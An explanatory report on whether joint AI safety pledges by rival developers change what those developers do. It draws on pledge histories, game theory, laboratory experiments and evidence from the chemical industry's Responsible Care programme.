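# Do joint safety statements by rival AI developers change what the developers do?

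## What counts as a joint statement, and what would count as change

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for customers, researchers and investors. Since 2015, they and their staff have also jointly endorsed more than a dozen public texts on AI safety. This report calls each such text a joint statement and anyone who endorses it a signatory. Some statements are a single sentence, while others contain eight separate promises. The signatories of most interest are the frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest capability of the time: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google with its laboratory Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. All five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026.

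Follow-through, meaning later conduct that matches a promise and that outsiders can check, does not by itself show that a joint statement changed what a company did. A company may sign a list of things it already does and keep every promise without changing anything. Or it may start something new a year later because a customer asked for it or a law required it, and people will credit the statement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies, recommends that signatories publish a progress report, for example six months after signing, partly to show whether they had acted differently from what they would have done "absent making such commitments".

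### Four kinds of statement

Open letters and sets of principles are the loosest kind of joint statement. CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reports in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that in January 2015 more than 70 scientists called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". They included all three co-founders of DeepMind, several other Google staff and the director of Microsoft Research. Sets of principles work the same way but come as a list. One of the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that "teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards".

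A pledge to a government is more specific. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of a White House fact sheet, lists eight promises by seven companies, including security testing before release and protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A pledge can also be very short. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before deployment.

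Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Such papers rarely promise anything, but they count as joint statements because employees of rival companies publicly recommend the same course of action.

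The last kind is the founding of a shared body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on frontier AI safety, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In September 2026 OpenAI announced it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* put the hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or early 2027. The announcement counts as the statement, and anything the body later does counts as conduct.

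*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. These endorsements are not quite a signed joint statement, but they are included here because rivals took the same public position on the same day.

The wording of a statement matters as much as its kind. Signatories of the 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons promised that "we will neither participate in nor support" making or using them, as quoted in Fortune (2018). A company can break that promise. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Because it contains no promise to break, outsiders can only ask whether the signatories later behaved as if they believed it, which leaves much more room for argument.

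### Who signs, and who has to keep the promise

Google DeepMind signed the 2018 weapons pledge as an organisation, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed it as an individual (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). A company's promise stays with the company when managers leave, whereas an employee can promise only their own conduct. A research scientist, for example, has no power to delay a launch.

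In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, but the comments beside the names are labelled as written "in a personal capacity". Chief executives are hard to classify because they can direct the company, but their personal signatures do not commit the board or the next chief executive. In the September 2026 accord, the executives signed for their firms. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI.

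People also change employers. John Schulman was at OpenAI when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and when he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. By July 2026 he was signing as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, was at Google Brain when it came out in 2016 and now runs Anthropic. So if a statement works by strengthening a signer's convictions, its effect may appear at a company that didn't exist when they signed.

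Joint statements have little legal force, whoever signs them. Donald Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Wang and colleagues observed that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the 2023 White House promises or to report progress on them to the public. Outsiders therefore depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

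### Model cards and frontier safety frameworks

Two documents carry most of that evidence. A model card (or system card) comes out with a particular model and reports its capabilities, its limits and the safety tests that the company ran. The 2023 White House signatories promised public reporting of this kind, and Wang and colleagues split the promise into seven items that a reader can look for:

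- capabilities
- limitations
- appropriate uses
- inappropriate uses
- safety evaluations
- risks to society
- the adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) behind the decision to deploy

A frontier safety framework is a standing policy that covers models not yet built. The fullest common description of one is in the commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The company first sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless something reduced it. It then assesses whether its models have reached those thresholds and how close they are. It explains which safeguards would keep the risk below each threshold, and what it will do if a model crosses one. The signatories committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard would be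 enough. In a hypothetical case, the threshold might be a model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and the safeguards might be filters on its answers and tighter security around its weights.

An outsider learns most by reading a company's framework and model card together. If the framework requires a test before every major release, and the card for the newest model has no such test or appears three weeks after launch, the gap is visible without inside help. Companies do not always use the same titles for these documents, so anyone checking follow-through has to go by their contents. Google DeepMind issued a model card and a separate Frontier Safety Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025, then a "Safety & Security Report" for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists all three in its references.

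The company writes both documents, which is a weakness. The Seoul signatories are also allowed to withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The 2023 White House signatories promised public reporting but did not otherwise commit to publishing proof of what they did. A missing entry can therefore mean that nobody ran the test or that someone ran it without reporting it. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test models or inspect a company's safety practices, can sometimes tell which.

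### Three tests

Whether a developer did what it promised depends on the exact scope of the promise. Wang and colleagues point out that the July 2023 White House commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A signatory could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still not break its promise. For the second round of commitments that September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

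To tell whether a statement caused a change, we would have to compare what a signatory does ($Y_1$) with what the same company would have done had it never signed ($Y_0$). The effect of the statement is $Y_1 - Y_0$, but no one can observe $Y_0$.

The natural substitute is to compare signatories with companies that did not sign. But companies choose whether to sign, and the careful ones may be readier to do so. The observed gap then has two parts:

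$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of signing} + \text{difference that was there anyway}$$

Suppose 8 of 10 signatories publish a safety framework and only 3 of 10 other companies do, a gap of 50 percentage points. If 6 of the signatories would have published one anyway, signing accounts for 20 of those points and prior differences for the other 30. In practice, nobody knows how many signatories would have published one anyway.

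A study can also underestimate a statement's effect. If companies that never signed copy the ones that did, the gap between the two groups shrinks. A company may also change its practice while negotiating the text, so that when it signs, it seems to be promising only what it already does.

Overlapping promises make it even harder to trace a change to one statement. Besides promising new safety frameworks, the Seoul signatories affirmed a list of "current best practices" that follows the eight White House promises of 2023 item by item. Nine of the 16 signatories had already made those promises in Washington. If one of the nine ran outside tests on a model in 2025, there is no good way to tell whether the Seoul statement, the White House promises or the company's own plans led to the tests. The frameworks, with their thresholds and publication deadline, were new, so they are the better place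 to look for an effect.

Some evidence does narrow the range, such as a new action taken soon after the signing or just before a deadline, or a company policy that adopts an unusual detail of the statement that the company is unlikely to have thought of alone. Internal documents and testimony from former staff would be stronger evidence, but they rarely become public.

**Did it last?** A promise can end by its own terms. The 2023 White House signatories meant theirs to hold until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Dropping a practice openly, with reasons, is therefore different from dropping it silently between one model card and the next. Duration matters because a promise that is easy to keep at first becomes harder to keep when a rival is about to launch ahead of the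 developer.

An invented company, Halden AI, shows how the answers can come apart. In June 2024 it signs a pledge with four parts.

- *Test every new model for help with biological weapons.* Halden has done this since 2023 and carries on. The act happens and lasts, and the pledge has nothing to do with it.
- *Let an outside evaluator repeat the tests.* Halden had no plan or budget for this. It hires an evaluator in September 2024 under a contract that cites the pledge, then drops the arrangement in 2026 when a competitor is about to launch. The act happened, very probably because of the pledge, and did not last.
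- *Publish a safety framework.* Nothing appears until January 2026, when a new law requires one. The act happens late, and the law is the likelier cause. (If legislators copied the requirement from the pledge, the pledge had an effect after all, by a longer road.)
- *Warn other developers of dangerous capabilities.* No sign of it. Such warnings would be private, so outsiders cannot tell.

As of February 2026, before Halden stopped working with the evaluator, three of the four promises had been kept. Only the use of the evaluator was clearly due, even in part, to the pledge.

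### The main statements, 2015 to December 2026

Two of the rows below, the 2023 call for a pause and the 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), are petitions that anyone could sign. They belong in the list because their signatories made demands directly of the developers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concerns the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before answering, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. The September 2023 row draws on the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

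| Date | Statement | Who signed | What they asked or promised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | Open letter on robust and beneficial AI | Researchers, including staff of DeepMind, Google and Microsoft | More safety research | CSER |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Authors at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities | Work on five accident problems | Amodei and colleagues |
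| Jan 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | 1,200 AI and robotics researchers, 2,342 others (to date) | 23 principles, including no corner-cutting on safety | Future of Life Institute |
| July 2018 | Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons | Over 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind; 2,400 people | No part in making or using such weapons | Conn |
| Mar 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | 31,810 people (to date) | Six-month halt to training models beyond GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute |
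| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; many scientists and public figures | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2023 | White House commitments, first round | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Eight promises on testing, security and public reporting | AGORA |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | A shared body on frontier safety | |
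| Sept 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability | The same eight promises | White House |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley summit agreement | Four developers | Government testing before deployment | Computer Weekly |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | A published safety framework by the next summit, in France | AGORA |
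| July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | Apple | The same eight promises | Wang and colleagues |
| July 2025 | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Authors at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and elsewhere | Study and preserve readable model reasoning | Korbak and colleagues |
| Autumn 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | 106,385 people (to date) | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Future of Life Institute |
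| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | 1,171 employees of frontier companies | US support for tools to pace AI development | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 12 Sept 2026 | Endorsements of a slower pace | The four biggest laboratories | Safety ahead of growth | Berkowitz |
| 15 Sept 2026 | Planned standards body | OpenAI, with Anthropic and Google | Industry safety standards | The Straits Times |
| 29 Sept 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal check on them, outside audit, board oversight | Mascellino |

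## What game theory and laboratory experiments predict

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, predicts fairly precisely when a joint announcement should change what companies do. The prediction depends mostly on what a company would gain by rushing while its rivals were careful.

### Two developers, two games

Suppose the invented company Halden AI has one rival, Orrin, and each has a new model ready. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to be careful (three months of safety tests before release) or fast (release now). The tables below list Halden's payoff first, and each point is $100 million of expected profit.

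Here is an assurance game, in which each company prefers to be careful as long as the other is too:

| | Orrin careful | Orrin fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Halden fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Halden's best choice depends on $p$, the probability it assigns to Orrin being careful. Being careful is worth $4p$ on average, and being fast is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, or $p + 2$. Being careful is therefore the better choice if $p$ is above 2/3. If Halden thinks Orrin is equally likely to be careful or fast, being careful is worth 2 and being fast is worth 2.5, so Halden rushes. Orrin reasons the same way, so both rush and each gets 2.

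Now the two companies announce together that they will test first, and each becomes 80% confident that the other will. Being careful is then worth 3.2 on average and being fast 2.8, so both test and each gets 4, without any enforcement.

Change one number and the announcement stops working. Suppose customers tend to stay with whichever model reaches them first, so that a company launching fast against a careful rival earns 5 instead of 3:

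| | Orrin careful | Orrin fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Halden fast** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Halden gets more by being fast whether Orrin is careful (5 against 4) or fast (2 against 0), so it would rush even if it were certain that Orrin would keep its word. Both companies rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had been careful.

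An inspection with a penalty can change this. Say an inspector catches half of all fast launches and fines the developer $F$ points each time, an average of $0.5F$ per fast launch. Against a careful rival, launching fast then earns $5 - 0.5F$, which is less than the 4 points from testing once the fine exceeds 2 points, or $200 million. Against a fast rival, it earns $2 - 0.5F$, which is less than the 0 points from testing once the fine exceeds 4 points, or $400 million. If the fine is above $400 million, Halden tests no matter what Orrin does. If the inspector catches only one fast launch in ten, the two thresholds rise to $1 billion and $2 billion.

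Between the thresholds, the companies are again in an assurance game. With a fine of $300 million and a 50% chance of detection, each company prefers to be careful if the other is careful and fast if the other is fast. An announcement can then lead both to be careful, so a penalty too small to secure good conduct alone may still be large enough to make a joint statement work.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

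Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can be useful, and offer two tests of a stated intention. The statement is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when telling the truth. If two friends want to have dinner together and one says "I'm going to the Italian place", the statement passes both tests.

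The statement "We will test before launch" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game it is self-committing, because Halden wants to be careful if it expects Orrin to be careful. But it is not self-signalling, an objection Robert Aumann raised in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). With the payoffs above, if Halden secretly plans to rush, it earns 3 if Orrin is careful and 2 if Orrin is fast. It therefore wants Orrin to be careful, and would make the same announcement as it would if it were honest. Aumann concluded that Orrin learns nothing from the announcement.

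Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's objection seriously but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this disagreement in the laboratory. Experiments of this type suggest that the payoffs matter, and that agreements are fragile in exactly the games Aumann had in mind. His objection no longer applies if rushing alone is worse for a company than rushing alongside its rival. If customers punished the one careless company so heavily that its payoff fell from 3 to 1, Halden would not want Orrin to be careful when it planned to rush itself, so its promise would be believable.

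Cheap talk also helps to explain why so many joint statements are vague. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the speaker knows something that the listener does not and wants to exaggerate it by a fixed amount. Say a developer's true carefulness is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and it wants the public to believe a figure 10 points too high. The public knows this, so it discounts any exact number. It can still believe a choice between two words. Let developers below some cut-off $a$ say "basic" and those above it say "strong". The public then takes "basic" to mean $a/2$, the average of that group, and "strong" to mean $(100 + a)/2$. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the words, so the figure it wants believed, $a + 10$, must lie midway between those two averages:

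$$a + 10 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a}{2} + \tfrac{100 + a}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = 30$$

A developer at 28 wants the public to believe it is at 38. If it said "strong", the public would assume 65, which is further from 38 than the 15 they would assume from "basic", so it truthfully says "basic". The more companies want to exaggerate, the vaguer a believable statement has to be. If they want to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the cut-off falls to zero and the words carry no information.

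The other way to be believed is to send a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of such signals, a job applicant proves ability by getting an education that a less able applicant would not find worthwhile. The same reasoning works in the assurance game. If Orrin distrusts Halden, both rush and Halden gets 2. If Orrin believes Halden, Halden gets 4 by being careful or 3 by rushing. Being believed is therefore worth 2 extra points to a Halden that means to be careful, but only 1 to a Halden that means to rush. A public act costing $150 million would be worthwhile only for the careful one. This fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where being believed is worth 3 points to a company that means to rush and still only 2 to one that means to be careful. There the act has to cost a company more if it means to rush. Giving a third-party evaluator early access to a model may be such an act, since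 it takes a careful developer some staff time but might make a careless one miss its launch date.

### Promises that keep the law away

Legislators and voters also hear these statements, and a company may promise restraint to persuade them that a law is unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, starting from the fact that people must inform themselves, organise and lobby to get a law passed. Companies can therefore head off a law by improving their conduct until the remaining gain from legislation is no longer worth that effort.

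Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 10, and campaigning for it would cost 4. If the companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 6, the law would add only 4, which is no more than the cost of campaigning, so nobody campaigns. The public gets 6, the same as it would have gained from the law after the cost of the campaign, and the companies provide less than the law would have required. If a scandal lowers the cost of campaigning to 1, the companies have to provide 9 to prevent a campaign. If campaigning would cost 12, they don't have to provide anything, because the law wouldn't be worth campaigning for.

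So voluntary action should appear when a law becomes a real possibility, grow with the threat and shrink when the threat recedes. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that an increase in membership led firms to cut their releases. That measure is imperfect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who object to pollution. The companies in the model head off the law with actual restraint. A promise alone would head it off only if voters and legislators couldn't distinguish it from restraint, or didn't check.

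Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, offers a different account of agreements in which a government gives companies publicity and modest help for reaching environmental goals. They may be weak tools that governments fall back on when political opposition has made something stronger impossible. On that account pledges appear when a law is out of reach, and there is little reason to expect much from them. The two theories make opposite predictions about timing, although both may be true of different pledges. (Whether AI pledges have in fact delayed legislation is in dispute.)

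### Racing models

AI developers differ somewhat from chemical firms if being first is worth a great deal. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams race to build one transformative AI. Each team has a capability $c$, with every value from 0 to $\mu$ equally likely, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works. The enmity $e$ ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

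Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, their own included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth $se$. The cut also makes disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ in the $1/n$ of cases in which the team, one of $n$, would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

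$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

(Safety cannot exceed 1, so if the formula gives more than that, teams take every precaution.) The probability of disaster is $1 - s$. With $\mu = 1$, the formulas for this case and for the case in which every team knows every team's capability give these risks:

| Enmity | What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
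|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The percentages depend entirely on the assumptions, so only the comparisons are useful. Risk usually rises with the number of teams and always falls as enmity between them decreases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging projects, and a joint statement could help with this. Surprisingly, knowing more about capability increases the risk in their model, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks. This is a concern for model cards, which report capabilities as well as safety tests. It doesn't count against publishing the tests themselves, since their model does not cover what happens when teams can see each other's precautions.

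Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, use an approach much closer to the tables above in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, don't keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm falls on people other than the buyers.

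Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the prisoner's dilemma table. More trust raises $p$. A larger shared upside raises the 4, and lower exposure raises the 0 that a company gets when it is careful alone. A smaller advantage from cheating reduces the 5, and a larger shared downside reduces the 2. They cite the Asilomar principles as a statement that helps companies form stable expectations of one another. Such a statement mainly raises $p$, but in a true prisoner's dilemma no value of $p$ makes cooperation the better choice for a company. Their other proposals, including joint research, more openness and rewards or penalties, also change the payoffs.

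Askell and colleagues also warn that modeling the game as played once is too pessimistic, because developers meet again at every release. Suppose that if Halden rushes one launch, Orrin rushes every launch after it, and let $\delta$ be the weight Halden gives to each next round relative to the current one. Being careful throughout earns Halden $4/(1-\delta)$. Cheating now earns 5 and then 2 in every later round, or $5 + 2\delta/(1-\delta)$. Being careful is at least as good once $\delta$ reaches 1/3, which is not demanding for companies that expect to be in business for years. This argument fails if a company believes that the next model will settle the race, or if Orrin cannot tell that Halden cheated. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make the game more like one played once. They also note that without a clear agreement there may be no sharp line between keeping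 to it and breaking it. Precise wording therefore matters because it lets rivals see a breach.

### What people do in the laboratory

People who play these games for money cooperate more than the theory predicts, and they cooperate even more when they can talk. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effects from experiments in which individual and group interests conflict. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. A 1995 review by David Sally also found that meeting and talking raised the rate of cooperation, by about 40 percentage points on average.

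Balliet found that face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21 on cooperation, compared with 0.46 for written messages. Communication also had a stronger effect in larger groups. A published statement is closer to a written message, although the executives or researchers behind it may well have met to draft it.

One explanation for the gap between theory and behaviour is that the players' real payoffs differ from those the experimenter assigned. Farrell and Rabin remark that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as though it were a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate if the other does. A player who would feel bad about breaking a promise gains less from defecting, and if players feel bad enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game of this kind, called an assurance game.

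The experiment most similar to the AI pledges is about climate policy. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries set a common goal, announce their own contributions and submit to a review that carries no penalties. In slides for a talk, Barrett (2015) described the review as "cheap talk" that in theory should not affect behaviour. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* by having 195 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of five.

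Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each, 15 red chips worth €1 each, and a fund of €19. Each chip given to the common pool paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero when the group gave all 100 chips. In that range, giving a red chip cost a student €1 and brought expected benefits of €0.45 to that student and €2.25 to the group as a whole. Each student ended with €24 if everyone cooperated fully and €14.50 if everyone acted purely out of self-interest.

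The groups first chose a target, then each player made a nonbinding pledge, and then they contributed in two rounds. In some groups, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

In every version, the average target was higher than the average pledge, which was higher than the average contribution. The prospect of a review raised targets and pledges but had much less effect on contributions. Contributions were highest with a review at the end, at 19% more than with no review. That difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard ($P = 0.112$), though it would have cut the average risk of the €20 loss from 84% to 62%. Other designs, in which players can test a partner's willingness to cooperate without risk, have had better results.

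Barrett and Dannenberg estimate the effect of review in steps. Reviews at the start or the end raised players' proposals for the target by about 13 chips. Pledges rose by 0.21 chips for each extra chip in the target, and contributions rose by 0.31 chips for each extra chip pledged. Together, these steps add less than one chip to a player's contribution, out of the 20 chips each player had. Higher pledges also made players expect more from one another, which adds roughly one more chip. However, only the review was assigned at random. Players who already meant to give generously probably pledged more, so the later steps may overstate the effect of pledges.

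Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. In the final review, players gave themselves an average grade of 2.4, while their peers gave them 3.6 (lower is better). In the six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer, an average of 1.66 members per group contributed almost nothing in the first round, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups. When the other members of those six groups saw this, they cut their own contributions in the second round.

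*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effects, found that punishment raised cooperation in laboratory experiments by 0.70 standard deviations and reward raised it by 0.51, a difference that was not statistically significant. The effect was about the same whether or not a central authority handed out the incentives. If that holds for companies, an industry body could raise cooperation as much as a government could, provided it was willing to punish its own members and competition law allowed it to.

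### From students to companies

A student with €24 at stake is a poor model of a company with billions at stake. The student decides alone, in an hour or two, and may care more about seeming decent than about the money, whereas a board, investors and lawyers all have a say in a company's decisions. Even if a person would give up a few euros to keep a promise, it doesn't follow that a company would give up a sum in proportion to its revenue.

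Unlike in the real world, experimenters can decide at random who gets a review, so the groups without one show what would have happened otherwise. Experiments are therefore useful for comparisons, such as whether review changes words more than deeds, but they are nearly useless for predicting how many developers will keep a given promise. The students had the advantage of seeing exactly what everyone had contributed, which outsiders rarely can with AI companies. But the companies meet repeatedly and have journalists and their own employees watching them, which also favours cooperation.

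### Predictions to test

The theory and the experiments together suggest several patterns to look for in the developers' records.

- Signatories should mostly keep promises that cost them little, such as publishing a document. They should break more of those that would delay a launch. If they keep the expensive ones too, without any penalty, they are probably in something like an assurance game.
- Promises that outsiders can check should hold up better than promises about private conduct.
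- Statements should become more ambitious faster than conduct does.
- If Maxwell and colleagues are right, pledges should cluster when legislation is likely, and follow-through should weaken when the threat fades. If Lyon's account fits better, pledges should appear when legislation is blocked, and follow-through should be weak from the start.
- Once one signatory visibly breaks a promise, others should begin to relax their own practice.
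- Safety work should suffer most when the leading developers are close together, or when a new competitor joins them.
- Companies that did something expensive at the time of signing, such as giving outside evaluators real access, should keep more of their other promises than companies that only signed.

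## What happened when other industries made joint promises

Some older industries have relied on joint promises for decades, long enough for researchers to compare more than a hundred companies that signed with more than a thousand that didn't sign. Nobody has done this for AI, where only a handful of companies build frontier models and the first detailed pledge dates from 2023. The best evidence comes from the US chemical industry, whose larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year since 1987, whether or not their owners signed a joint promise.

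### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the large producers realised they could not repair their reputations alone. In October 1989 their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

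Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices covering areas such as emergency planning and pollution prevention. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, but no outsider had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled any, and one of its board members said the approach had no force behind it.

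King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each plant they calculated $E - E^*$, where $E$ is the plant's emissions and $E^*$ is the emissions they would expect from a plant of its size and line of business that year. A positive number means the plant was dirtier than its peers. By this measure, the companies in the programme were dirtier than others when it began. They were also larger and better known.

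From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. Compared with the years before the programme, and allowing for size and other characteristics, non-members' annual rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by less than 2.

When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, so they did not conclude that joining made companies worse. This was a weak test because it depended on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They were more confident that members had not improved faster than non-members. They also suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more than members by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

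### Separating the programme from the companies that joined it

Members may have differed from non-members before they joined. In the chemical industry, a company might join because it found pollution hard to reduce and wanted advice or protection from criticism, or because it already planned to clean up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant under study. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow must spend that money anyway, so joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper. Joining covers all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change. If plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner when pressure elsewhere leads their owners to join, the programme probably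 caused the improvement. Economists call such a reason an instrumental variable. For companies with only one plant, they used other reasons, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

In an early draft of the study, a simple comparison put pollution per employee roughly 20% higher at members' plants than at similar plants. With the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of the original gap would have existed without membership. Plausible effects ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

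The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and gave a worse result. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The estimate depends on the data and method, but neither version shows the reduction that members had promised.

The method can also be wrong when pressure in one place affects pollution in another, as it would if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana. In that example, however, the error would make Responsible Care look better than it was.

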